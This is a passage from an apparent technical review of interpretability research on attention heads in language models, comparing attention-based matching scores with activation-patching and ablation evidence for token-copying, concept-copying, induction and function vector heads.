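A head that put 0.35 of its weighted attention on *p* and 0.50 on *ane* would have a total of 0.85 on the word but a last-token matching score of 0.50. A single-token copier that put 0.85 on the next random token would have a next-token matching score of 0.85. The same cut-off would exclude more whole-word copiers than single-token copiers, even if both put the same share of their attention on what they were copying. Ranking heads separately on each score avoids comparing the two scales, but it can still favour a head that attends mostly to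 the last token of a word over one that attends to the whole word.

Multi-word names add to the problem. If a model's vocabulary had one token for "Paul" and one for "Chambers", a head that copied a word at a time should attend to "Paul" first. Under the last-token matching score, that would be a miss, because the unit to copy is the full name. Feucht and colleagues used names because their 2024 results suggested that models handle multi-token words and names in much the same way. Even so, a head that copies single words but not full names would score too low. Averaging scores separately for each type of name would reveal such heads, as would repeating the test with ordinary words like "windowpane".

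## How the causal copying scores are computed

Feucht and colleagues used activation patching to test whether a head's output helps the model repeat a word, which the last-token matching score doesn't test. They defined two causal scores: the token copying score, for heads that copy one token at a time, and the concept copying score, for heads that copy whole words.

### The clean and corrupted prompts

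The clean prompt is the prompt for the last-token matching score with the first token of the name added at the end. To make the corrupted prompt, Feucht and colleagues replace everything before the newline with new random tokens. The text after the newline stays the same but no longer repeats the text before it.

In this small version, "waxwing" stands in for a name, and the other tokens are invented:

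| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | lamp | 7 | of | w | ax | wing | newline | lamp | 7 | of | w |
| Corrupted | tree | and | blue | 4 | cup | ing | newline | lamp | 7 | of | w |

The researchers take a head's output at position 10, the second "of", from the clean run and patch it into the corrupted run at the same position. Later layers respond to the change, so the score includes effects that pass through them, which the copying score of Olsson and colleagues leaves out.

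For the concept copying score, the researchers measure the probability of *ax* at position 11, where the model has just read *w*. For the token copying score, they use a random span instead of a name and measure the probability of its first token at position 10, where they made the patch.

A head that copies whole words should attend from the second "of" to *wing* in the clean run and add some of the word's meaning to the running state at "of". Patching puts that meaning into the corrupted run, even though "waxwing" does not appear in the first half of the corrupted prompt. If *ax* then becomes more likely after *w*, the patched output must be the cause, because nothing else has changed.

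### The two formulas

Write $c_1 \dots c_m$ for the tokens of a name and $r_1 \dots r_m$ for those of a random span, as before. Let $p_{\text{patched}}^{(l,h)}$ stand for the corrupted prompt with the clean output of head $h$ in layer $l$ patched in at $x'_n$, the last of the repeated random tokens. The scores are

$$\mathrm{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \left[P\big(c_2 \mid p_{\text{patched}}^{(l,h)}\big) - P\big(c_2 \mid p_{\text{corrupt}}\big)\right]$$

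$$\mathrm{TokenCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left[P\big(r_1 \mid p_{\text{patched}}^{(l,h)}\big) - P\big(r_1 \mid p_{\text{corrupt}}\big)\right]$$

Feucht and colleagues used 1,024 names for the first score. The subtraction matters because the corrupted prompt also ends in *w*, and the model may give *ax* some probability just from patterns learned from English text.

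For example, patching one head might change the probabilities for three words like this (all the figures are invented):

| Word | Second token | Corrupted run | Patched run | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| waxwing | *ax* | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| windowpane | *p* | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| cardinals | *inals* | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

The head's concept copying score is the average rise, 0.003. If patching the same head changed the probability of the first token of three random spans by 0.001, 0 and −0.001, its token copying score would be zero. The head would then appear to copy words but not arbitrary tokens.

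Real concept copying scores are smaller than this. The highest in Llama-2-7b was 0.0011, a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point. A small rise is not surprising, because all the other heads keep their corrupted outputs. The rise is enough to rank the head above others but far too small to restore the model's ability to copy the name.

### Why the concept score uses the second token

The word "cardinals" splits into the tokens *card* and *inals*. A head that copies only *card* has no obvious way to make *inals* more likely afterwards. Feucht and colleagues argue on their project page that a head copying the word's meaning should have information about all of its tokens, so it should raise the probability of later tokens as well as the next one.

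They also measured the effect on the first token of each name, but set this measure aside because it doesn't separate the two kinds of head. A head could make *card* more likely either because it copies the next token or because it copies a whole word that begins with *card*.

A rise in the second token doesn't prove that a head carries the whole word. The prompt supplies the *w* of "waxwing", so the head might carry only the information that some kind of bird comes next, which could be enough to favour *ax* after *w*. A stricter test would use pairs of related words with the same first token. If a tokenizer split "warbler" into *w*, *ar*, *bler*, a head carrying "waxwing" should raise *ax* but not *ar*, whereas a head carrying only "bird" might raise both.

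### The control with random tokens

A head might also raise *ax* by copying a list of tokens regardless of their meaning. Feucht and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much each head raised the second token of a random span. Some heads raised it, but in all four models the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect on the second token of a name. They took this as preliminary evidence that concept copiers copy meaningful units.

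The control is rightly called preliminary, because it compares only the largest effects. In Llama-2-7b, the top concept copier scored 0.0011, about ten times the second-highest score, so the second-highest must have been about 0.0001. An effect three times smaller than 0.0011 would be about 0.0004. Some head could therefore have raised the second random token more than any concept copier except the top one raised the second token of a name.

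Using probabilities also makes the comparison uneven. The second token of a name is often a plausible continuation of the first, but a particular random token is usually very unlikely to follow another. When a head increases a token's logit by a given amount, the token's probability rises more if it started higher. Adding 1 to the logit takes a probability of 1% to about 2.7%, a rise of 1.7 percentage points, but takes 0.001% only to about 0.0027%, a rise almost a thousand times smaller.

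A head could therefore raise the logits of both second tokens equally and still appear to have a larger effect on names. Measuring the change in log-probability would largely remove this problem, because the two rises in the example would then be 0.98 and 1.00. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), a paper on a faster substitute for patching, uses log-probability in its experiments.

### Late heads and the concept copying score

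The concept copying score is biased against heads in late layers. This is a deduction from how the model works, not an experimental result. The patch changes the running state at "of", but the researchers measure its effect one position later, at *w*. For the patch to have an effect there, a head in a layer after the patched one has to attend from *w* back to "of" and move the information to *w*, and heads in late layers have fewer layers after them where this can happen.

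No heads come after the last layer, so a last-layer head must have a concept copying score of exactly zero, whatever its output contains. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers of 32 heads, so 32 of its 1,024 heads will score zero regardless of the data used in the experiment.

The limit could affect earlier layers too. If the last heads that bring information from "of" to *w* were in layer 20, every head in layer 20 or above would score zero. Layer 20 is included because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output. Below layer 20, the earlier a head's layer, the more later heads could usually pick up its output.

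Late heads that score zero may still copy words in normal use. Once the model has processed *w*, a late head could attend from that token to *wing* and directly make *ax* more likely. The patch doesn't detect this because it changes the head's output only at "of".

The token copying score has no such limit. The patch and the measurement are at the same position, so even a last-layer head can affect the prediction by adding to the running state there.

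This affects where the two kinds of head seem to be. Among the 16 highest-scoring heads of each kind in each model, Feucht and colleagues found that concept copiers were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while token copiers were more scattered and more likely to be in late layers. The scores could produce some of this difference even if both kinds were spread evenly through a model. The finding is good evidence that the early-middle layers contain concept copiers, but weak evidence that the late layers don't.

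Patching at *w* and measuring *ax* there would remove the layer limit but bring back the ambiguity, because *ax* would then be the next token, which a token copier could also raise. A better check would use the scores for the first token of a name, which have no layer limit and which Feucht and colleagues calculated but set aside. A late head that raised the first tokens of names but not those of random spans might be a concept copier that the main score had missed. The last-token matching score could also help find such heads, since it doesn't depend on later layers.

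### How much patching costs

Calculating a matching score for every head over 1,024 prompts takes 1,024 runs of the model. Patching takes a separate run for each head on each prompt, so Llama-2-7b, with 1,024 heads, needs 1,048,576 patched runs for 1,024 names. Each prompt also needs a clean run to save the heads' outputs and an unpatched corrupted run for comparison, for a total of 1,050,624 runs. If a run took a tenth of a second, the matching score would take less than two minutes and the concept copying score about 29 hours. The token copying score uses a different set of prompts, so it would take about another 29 hours.

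These counts assume that every patched run starts from scratch, which isn't necessary. A patch at the second "of" can't affect earlier positions or layers, so a program could save the results of the unpatched corrupted run and recompute only the last two positions, in the layers after the patched head. In a 60-token prompt, this would take about one-sixtieth of the calculation of a full run on average (two positions out of 60, through half the layers), so all 1,024 patches would take about as much calculation as 17 full runs. Running time would fall by less than the amount of calculation, because the computer still has to load the model's weights to process two positions. The results would be exactly the same as with full runs.

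### Estimating the effect with gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effects for all the heads at once. It uses a gradient, which describes how quickly the model's prediction would change if each number in a head's output changed very slightly. Multiplying these rates by the actual differences between the clean and corrupted outputs gives an estimate of what patching would do:

$$P\big(c_2 \mid p_{\text{patched}}^{(l,h)}\big) - P\big(c_2 \mid p_{\text{corrupt}}\big) \approx \left(a_{\text{clean}}^{(l,h)} - a_{\text{corrupt}}^{(l,h)}\right) \cdot \nabla_a P\big(c_2 \mid p_{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

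Here $a^{(l,h)}$ is the head's output at the patched position. If that output had only two components, (0.5, 0.2) in the clean run and (0.1, 0.4) in the corrupted run, the difference would be (0.4, −0.2). With a gradient of (0.010, 0.005), the estimated rise in probability would be $0.4 \times 0.010 - 0.2 \times 0.005 = 0.003$.

A backward pass, the calculation that computes gradients in training, gives the gradient for every head. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used this method to find heads in models that process images and text, and reports that it takes two forward passes (ordinary runs) and one backward pass. For 1,024 names, that is 2,048 forward and 1,024 backward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to 4,096 ordinary runs, about 1/256 of the number for full patching without the savings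 described above.

The estimate assumes that the prediction changes at a constant rate from the corrupted output to the clean one. This can be a good approximation for small effects. If a patch raises a token's logit by 0.1 from a starting probability of 1%, the true rise in probability is 0.00104 and the estimate is 0.00099. If it raises the logit by 3, the true rise is about 0.16 but the estimate is only 0.03. Concept copying scores are small, so this particular error should matter little for them.

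Attention in later layers is a more serious problem for the concept score. *AtP* (2024), a study of attribution patching, found two ways the method can miss components with real effects. One occurs when attention is saturated, meaning that a head puts almost all its attention on one token. Small changes to the match scores then barely change the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change might move the attention to other tokens.

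The concept copying score only measures effects that pass through later attention. In the corrupted run, a later head at *w* might put nearly all its attention on the start of the text. A patched-in word meaning at "of" could draw that attention away, but the gradient would barely reflect this. The corrected method in *AtP* wouldn't solve this problem. It recalculates the attention weights when the researcher patches a head's queries or keys, but here the patch is to one head's output and the saturated attention is in a later head.

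### A check on Llama-3.1-70B

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of attribution patching on individual heads in a large model. They gave Llama-3.1-70B sequences of words in patterns such as AAABAAA, where the correct next word is B. They scored each head by how much patching its output from intact prompts into prompts with scrambled patterns raised the probability of the correct answer. The model has 5,120 heads, so full patching over 200 prompts would take more than a million runs.

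Pinier and colleagues compared the estimates with full patching on the same prompts. The Pearson correlation was 0.983, and the two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. But the rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60. The high Pearson correlation probably comes from a few heads with large effects, which both methods measure well, while many of the others have effects so small that a tiny error can change their rank.

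Attribution patching therefore identified the leading heads well on this task but ranked the rest poorly. Pinier and colleagues warn that the full rankings are not interchangeable, and that a check on one model doesn't guarantee the same accuracy in others. The theory in *When Attribution Patching Lies* predicts such a difference between models, with large errors in Pythia-410M and small ones in GPT-2 on a task of completing sentences with one of two names.

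The check also tells us more about the token copying score than about the concept copying score. Pinier and colleagues patched each head at the last position of the prompt and measured the answer's probability there, as the token copying score does. They didn't test an effect that later heads have to carry to the next position.

Researchers can reduce the risk by estimating the effects of all heads and then patching some of them in full. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in the estimates, so a few exact measurements could remove most of it. For Llama-2-7b, fully patching the 50 heads with the highest estimates would take 51,200 runs over 1,024 names, about 5% of the runs needed for all heads. This would correct the leading scores but wouldn't find heads that the estimates had missed. For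 those, *AtP* recommends patching random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

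## How far the attention and causal rankings agree in four models

Feucht and colleagues calculated both matching scores and both copying scores for every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, which have 1,024 heads each. The heads with the largest causal effects tended to attend where a copying head should. But the matching and copying scores agreed only moderately, and the study does not show how many of the leading copying heads a researcher would find from attention alone.

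### Correlations over all the heads

In Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlated with next-token matching scores at r = 0.63, and concept copying scores correlated with last-token matching scores at r = 0.44. Squaring r gives the share of variation in the copying scores that a linear fit to the matching scores explains, which is about 40% for token copying and about 19% for concept copying.

The correlations were statistically significant in all four models, but that doesn't show they were strong. With 1,024 heads, any correlation above about 0.10 gives a p-value below 0.001, and a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation. Feucht and colleagues say their scatterplots look quite noisy.

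The lower figure for concept copying doesn't have to mean that attention is a worse guide to it. The concept copying score is biased against late heads, so a late head that attended strongly to the ends of words would lower the correlation even if it did copy words. Most of the effects are also a hundredth of a percentage point or less, so the choice of names may change a head's score a good deal. Suppose two separate sets of names gave concept copying scores that correlated at only 0.6. The noise would then keep even a perfect measure of attention from correlating above 0.77, and an observed correlation of 0.44 would correspond to about 0.57 without it. Feucht and colleagues could estimate the noise by splitting their 1,024 names in half and comparing the scores from each half.

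### What the correlations leave out

A researcher looking for copying heads usually wants the top 16 or 32, but most of the heads in these correlations hardly copy.

If both scores were normally distributed, about four heads would be in the top 16 of both rankings at a correlation of 0.63, and about two at 0.44. Two unrelated rankings would share an average of 0.25 heads in their top 16. The attention ranking would therefore find far more of the top causal heads than chance would, but still miss most of them.

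The real scores are far from normally distributed, so the true overlap could be much higher or lower. Concept copying in Llama-2-7b is an extreme case because one head, 14.1, scored 0.0011, about ten times the second-highest score. Even if 100 heads had scored 0.0001 and the rest zero, head 14.1 would account for 57% of the variation in the scores. The correlation among the other 1,023 heads would then depend heavily on head 14.1's last-token matching score. It would be about 0.60 if that score were two standard deviations above the average, and about 0.26 if it were twelve. A rank correlation, or the same correlation computed without head 14.1, would remove this uncertainty.

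Feucht and colleagues also plotted the matching scores of the top 16 heads in each causal ranking for Llama-2-7b, and of the top 64 for all four models. The token copiers tended to have high next-token matching scores and the concept copiers high last-token matching scores. These plots are better evidence than the correlations because they concern the heads that matter. But they don't show whether a head with a high matching score is likely to copy, which is what someone who wants to avoid patching needs to know.

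Even if every leading token copier has a high next-token matching score, most heads with high scores may not be leading copiers. Suppose that all of the top 16 token copiers had next-token matching scores above 0.5, but so did 48 other heads. Three-quarters of the heads above 0.5 would then not be leading copiers. Feucht and colleagues could have used their scores to count how many heads were in the top 16 by both attention and causal effect, but the only overlap they report is between the two causal rankings.

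### Three heads in Llama-2-7b

Some heads attend to both kinds of target, so sorting them by attention alone could mislead a researcher. Head 11.2, a leading token copier, attended to *ane* in the "windowpane" example, as expected of a concept copier. A list of concept copiers based on last-token matching might well include this head, although its strongest known effect is on single random tokens.

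Conversely, a researcher could mistake head 13.23, a concept copier, for a token copier. Its next-token matching score reaches 0.20, which is low for a token copier but still above a cut-off of, say, 0.15. Comparing the head's rank on the two matching scores would probably be safer than using a fixed cut-off.

Matching scores can't show how far head 14.1 is ahead of the other concept copiers, because they can't go above 1. If the runner-up scored 0.3, for example, head 14.1 could not score ten times as much. At best, head 14.1 could rank first by matching score, which might be enough for choosing which heads to study.

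### Different heads for tokens and for words

The two causal scores were negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. The top-ranked heads for copying tokens and for copying concepts were mostly different, though they overlapped more in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b than in the Llama models. Feucht and colleagues conclude that copying tokens and copying concepts are separate roles.

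They add that each model has a few heads that seem to do both, because these heads appear in the top 64 of both causal rankings. But two unrelated rankings of 1,024 heads would share four of their top 64 on average ($64 \times 64 / 1{,}024 = 4$), so chance alone would produce about as many shared heads. A head near the very top of both rankings would be better evidence that some heads do both, because chance overlaps are rare there.

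Some of the negative correlation may come from the concept copying score's bias against late heads, which the token copying score doesn't share. If many late heads copy tokens, the two scores will tend to be negatively correlated even if the heads' real abilities are unrelated. Comparing the scores only within the first half of the layers would reduce this problem. The bias is also a reason to give more weight to the ablations below, which have no layer limit themselves but use rankings that have one.

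### Scores during training

The developers of OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b released copies from many points in training. Feucht and colleagues used these to track both kinds of score for the four strongest token-copying heads and the four strongest concept-copying heads in each model.

In OLMo-2-7b, some of the leading concept copiers had high token copying scores earlier in training. Feucht and colleagues suggest that concept copiers may develop from token copiers. This order makes sense, because heads would be able to copy only tokens until earlier layers had learned to put a word's meaning at its last token, where later heads can copy it. Over training, the concept copiers also learned to attend to the ends of words, so both their attention and their effects changed.

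The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. Feucht and colleagues chose the heads by their scores at the end of training, so the curves can't show how often a token copier becomes a concept copier. Measuring that would require picking the leading token copiers at an early point in training and following all of them forward.

### Removing the copying heads

The ablations test whether the heads with the highest causal scores also matter for tasks that weren't used to find them. Feucht and colleagues gave each model a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that matched it item by item and stopped before the tenth word. In the French version, the first list might contain *neige* and *froid*, and the second would contain "snow" and "cold". The model was right if it predicted the first token of the missing word.

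They built such lists for translation from five languages into English, for synonyms and antonyms, and for changing English words to capitals or title case. In two more tasks, the second list repeated the first, using either English words or random tokens ("nonsense copying"). In the other tasks, they left out pairs whose words began with the same token, since a model could get those right by copying.

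For each model, they ablated the top *k* heads in one of the causal rankings, increasing *k* step by step, with 1,024 prompts for each task. They mean-ablated the heads at every position, using averages over 1,024 documents from the Pile. This removes the heads both while the model reads the first list and while it writes the second, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which stage depends on them.

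In Llama-2-7b, removing token copiers destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left its ability to translate and produce synonyms and antonyms largely intact. Removing concept copiers did the reverse. Neither ablation did much harm to copying English words, presumably because the model can copy a familiar word either by its tokens or by its meaning.

The opposite effects are the most convincing part of the result, because each ablation damages tasks that the other spares. If the ablated heads were simply important to the model in general, removing them would have damaged every task. If translation were simply a more fragile task, it would have suffered under both ablations. On the synonym task, for example, Llama-2-7b did poorly to begin with, but removing token copiers still didn't make it do worse.

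The other models mostly followed the same pattern, with some exceptions:

| Model | Training tokens | Token copiers removed | Concept copiers removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b | 2 trillion | Nonsense copying fails, but semantic tasks hold up | Semantic tasks fail, but nonsense copying holds up |
| Llama-3-8b | Over 15 trillion | Similar to Llama-2-7b | Similar to Llama-2-7b, though capitalisation seems to use both kinds of head |
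| OLMo-2-7b | 4 trillion | Similar to Llama-2-7b | Semantic tasks suffer most, but nonsense copying suffers too |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.3 trillion | Semantic tasks suffer as well | Semantic tasks suffer much more than surface-level ones |

In Pythia-6.9b, removing token copiers damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, but capitalisation and English copying held up fairly well. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may still be partly fused in Pythia because it had far less training than the other models. The training curves from OLMo-2-7b give this some support, but the models also differ in their training text and design. Repeating the ablations on an OLMo-2-7b checkpoint from about 0.3 trillion tokens would be a fairer test. If the amount of training is the reason, that checkpoint should behave more like Pythia than the fully trained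 OLMo does.

Word length explains only part of the pattern. In a smaller experiment on Llama-2-7b, with 256 prompts per task, Feucht and colleagues grouped words by number of tokens. Removing concept copiers harmed translation less for single-token French words than for multi-token words, but it still harmed translation more than it harmed verbatim copying. Token copiers may help with translation when the whole word is one token.

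In each of the two Llama models, the strongest concept copier is also, by a wide margin, the strongest function vector head, a head whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In Llama-2-7b this is head 14.1. Removing the top concept copiers therefore removes it too, and translation might suffer partly because the model loses information about the task. Ablating the other top concept copiers while leaving head 14.1 in place would show how much of the damage comes from them.

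### Moving a word's meaning between prompts

A patching experiment gives more direct evidence that concept copiers carry meaning. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b two translation prompts, each with five worked examples. One asked the model to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. They patched the outputs of the top concept copiers at the end of the first prompt into the end of the second, and repeated this for each new token the model produced.

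The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". The heads had changed which word it translated but not the output language. If they had carried the tokens of the Spanish or Italian word, the output should have been in one of those languages. The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, which also best separated translation from nonsense copying in the ablations. Eighty heads is about 8% of the model's heads, so the result describes what a large group does together and doesn't show that the 80th-ranked head carries meaning.

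### Paraphrase instead of copying

Feucht and colleagues also removed the models' token copiers, showed each model a sentence from Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* twice and let it begin a third copy. With its top 32 removed, Llama-2-7b kept the sense of the sentence but changed the wording. It moved phrases around, left out "not without pleasure" and turned "in many cases" into "many times". Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people may understand a written word but read it aloud as a related one, such as "parrot" for "canary".

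Llama-3-8b did something similar with computer code. Given a loop that collected every second item of a list, it wrote a single line that did the same job. The other three models failed to produce equivalent code. Pythia-6.9b's version of the Nabokov sentence was also much further from the original than the other models' versions, but it stayed much closer when the researchers removed only 16 heads and gave the model more of the sentence to start from.

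These are striking examples but weak evidence about the rankings. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 heads because removing that number produced paraphrases without stopping the models from copying altogether, and they show only a few outputs from each model. They don't compare these outputs with those produced after removing 32 other heads from the same layers. General damage to a model might also produce loose copies, so that comparison would help show whether paraphrasing is specific to losing token copiers.

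### The missing ablation

Every ablation of copying heads in the study's April 2025 preprint uses the causal rankings, not the attention rankings based on next-token or last-token matching scores. The results therefore show that the causal rankings identify heads with distinct functions, but not that they do so better than the attention rankings would.

The copying scores test heads one at a time, but the ablations remove them in groups. A head that shares a function with several others may have little effect when patched in alone, yet belong to a group the model needs. If that head attends to the right token, a matching score could identify it when the copying score doesn't.

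To settle the question, a researcher could rank the heads in each model by all four scores and remove the top 8, 16, 32, 64, 80 and 128 under each ranking, using the same tasks and the same mean-ablation. Removing random heads from the same layers would provide a baseline. If removing the top next-token matchers destroyed nonsense copying after as few removals as removing the top token copiers, and did as little harm to translation, patching would add little to the search for token copiers. It would also add little to the search for concept copiers if removing the top last-token matchers damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms as much as removing the top concept copiers.

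The most informative heads would be those on which the rankings disagree. The lists may share many heads, which could make the results of removing each list's top heads similar. The researcher should therefore also remove equal numbers of heads that rank high only on attention and heads that rank high only on causal effect. If removing the attention-only heads did nothing, they probably attend to the right token without contributing much. If it did as much harm as removing the causal-only heads, then patching one head at a time had missed something that matters.

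This would take far fewer runs than calculating the causal scores. The study's eleven tasks have 1,024 prompts each, so each list of heads needs 11,264 runs. Six lists from each of the two attention rankings would take 135,168 runs, about 13% of the 1,050,624 needed to calculate one causal score by full patching.

### Reading the attention of causally ranked heads

Researchers can also choose heads by their causal ranking and then use attention to see what those heads do on a new task. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) did this in *France or Spain or Germany or France* to study why people sometimes repeat an option in a list.

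"I will relocate to France or Germany or Italy or France" normally sounds redundant, but it sounds natural after a sentence explaining that the speaker will move to France or Germany early in life, or to Italy or France later. Boguraev and colleagues gave people the earlier sentence and asked them to complete the list after "Italy or". In each person's first trial, 72% repeated the first country. In a control, the earlier sentence listed the three countries and then mentioned one again ("but especially France"), and 28% repeated the first country. Among twelve language models, the larger ones generally showed the same contrast.

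To find out how Llama-2-7b does this, the researchers took the nine heads that Feucht and colleagues found to have the largest causal effects on copying. They measured how strongly each head attended, from the point where the model had to choose, to each country in the earlier sentence. The heads attended strongly to the second "France" after the full explanation, but not in the control.

Ordinary prefix matching could produce this attention pattern, though Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the heads attend selectively to the occurrence that makes the repetition meaningful. In the matching version, the earlier sentence contains "Italy or France" and the list breaks off after "Italy or", so an induction head should attend to "France" whatever the sentence means. The control has no "or" to match. The heads also attended much less to the repeated country when the earlier sentence had "France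 or Italy" instead, which fits prefix matching. Boguraev and colleagues themselves attribute the models' sensitivity to word order to induction heads matching surface patterns.

A better control would keep "France or Germany, or Italy or France" but remove the early and late stages of life. A reviewer suggested something close to this. The researchers replied that the two pairs would still imply separate circumstances, so they would expect people and models to treat the shorter version like the full explanation. Measuring the attention would still be useful, because if the nine heads attended to the second "France" just as strongly, their attention would not depend on the stated circumstances.

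A separate patching experiment found that the models distinguish two occurrences of the same country name. In its sentences, one "France" belonged with physics and the other with maths. When the researchers patched the running state from either one into a later, ambiguous "France", the matching subject became more likely to follow. This is causal evidence that the running states carry the context, but the experiment didn't involve the nine heads. Boguraev and colleagues never changed those heads' outputs on the repeated-country sentences, so the evidence that the heads cause the repetition comes from a different task, copying repeated random tokens. Ablating the nine heads and checking whether Llama-2-7b still repeated "France" would directly test their role in the repetition.

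## Heads that look like induction heads and heads that matter for few-shot tasks

A few-shot prompt gives several worked examples of a task and then a new input, as in "hot → cold, up → down, big →". The answer, "small", doesn't appear in the prompt, so a head that only copies tokens can't supply it. The model has to work out the task from the examples, with help from function vector (FV) heads, whose output represents the task. Researchers usually find induction heads by their attention patterns and FV heads by their causal effect, so studies that compare the two groups also provide evidence about how well attention patterns identify the heads a task depends on.

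### Finding FV heads by shuffling the examples

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as antonyms, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "down" and "up" with "cold". The examples no longer demonstrate the task.
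3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the average output in place of the head's own, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

Write $\tilde{p}$ for a shuffled prompt, $y$ for its right answer and $\bar{a}_t^{(l,h)}$ for the average output of head $h$ in layer $l$ on task $t$. The FV score is the average over tasks and prompts of

$$P\big(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a^{(l,h)} := \bar{a}_t^{(l,h)}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde{p}\big)$$

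Suppose patching in a head's average output raised the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.16 on one prompt and from 0.20 to 0.22 on another (invented figures). The head's score would be the average increase, 0.04. The highest score in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, was about 0.053.

The copying scores of Feucht and colleagues patch in an output from a single prompt, whereas the FV score patches in an average. The prompts for a task differ in their examples and inputs, so most of what is specific to one prompt should average out, leaving what the prompts have in common. Shuffling a prompt keeps the same words in it, so a head that conveyed only that the answer should be a French word would probably have much the same output on the shuffled prompt, and the patch would change little.

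Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of GPT-J's ten highest-scoring heads to make one vector for each task, called a function vector. They then added this vector to the model's hidden state in prompts with an input but no examples. Over six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only inputs that GPT-J got right when it had ten examples. The combined output of these heads is therefore often enough to make GPT-J do the task without examples, but it doesn't work as well as giving the model ten examples.

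### Three heads out of ten in GPT-J

Todd and colleagues also measured prefix matching on repeated random tokens for every head in GPT-J. Three of the ten heads with the largest causal effects had high scores: 0.49 for head 8.1, 0.56 for head 12.10 and 0.31 for head 24.6. Several other heads with large causal effects had low scores, and some heads with high scores had little causal effect.

On few-shot prompts, the leading heads all attended mainly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would. In these prompts, "A:" comes before every answer and also ends the prompt, so a head that attends to what followed earlier occurrences of "A:" will attend to the answers. Some of the heads attended this way on few-shot prompts but not on random repeats.

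One possible explanation is that these heads find answers by the role the answers play in the examples, not by the tokens before them. Both methods lead to the same tokens on a few-shot prompt, but random tokens contain no questions or answers, so a head that relies on roles has nothing to find. Replacing the final "A:" with a label that appears nowhere else in the prompt would help distinguish the two methods. A head that matches tokens should then stop attending to the answers, while a head that recognises roles might still attend to them.

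An attention score therefore depends on the text used to measure it. A head with a low prefix-matching score on random text may still attend like an induction head when the text has a structure it can use. Searching GPT-J for few-shot heads using random repeats alone would have missed most of the top ten.

### Overlap in twelve models

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and FV heads on a larger scale, using seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7b, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for prefix matching on 50 random tokens repeated once, and for its FV effect on few-shot prompts with ten examples. They counted the top 2% of heads by prefix matching as induction heads and the top 2% by FV effect as FV heads.

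In seven of the twelve models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. FV heads also tended to be in slightly later layers. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two kinds of head are mostly distinct.

The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups are small. Pythia-6.9b has 1,024 heads, so the top 2% is about 20 heads, and two unrelated rankings would share 0.4 of these on average and most likely none. Pythia-70M has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. Zero overlap does show that the two scores pick out different heads, but not whether the scores are related.

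The percentiles are more informative than the overlap at a 2% cut-off. In most models, the FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, and the induction heads were at a similar level for FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, this is a rank of about 50 to 100, well outside the top 20 but far above the average. A typical FV head therefore attends more like an induction head than most heads do. A 10% cut-off would have produced much more overlap.

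### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Because the two scores are related, removing the heads that rank highest for prefix matching may also remove heads that matter for few-shot tasks. Earlier studies, including *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024), found that ablating heads chosen by prefix matching reduced few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt suspected that much of this drop occurred because some of the ablated heads were FV heads.

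They tested this with what they call ablation with exclusion. To remove *n* induction heads, they took the *n* heads with the highest prefix-matching scores after leaving out any in the top 2% for FV score. They removed FV heads in the same way, leaving out heads in the top 2% for prefix-matching score. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks with 100 prompts each.

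Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing FV heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing FV heads still hurt accuracy severely, and the gap between the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads widened as models got larger. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

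In the seven models with no overlap, none of the top 2% of induction heads is in the top 2% for FV score, so excluding FV heads can't change the first 2% of heads removed. The difference in these models must come from heads lower in the prefix-matching ranking, where most FV heads lie. These heads are moderately good prefix matchers with a large effect on few-shot tasks.

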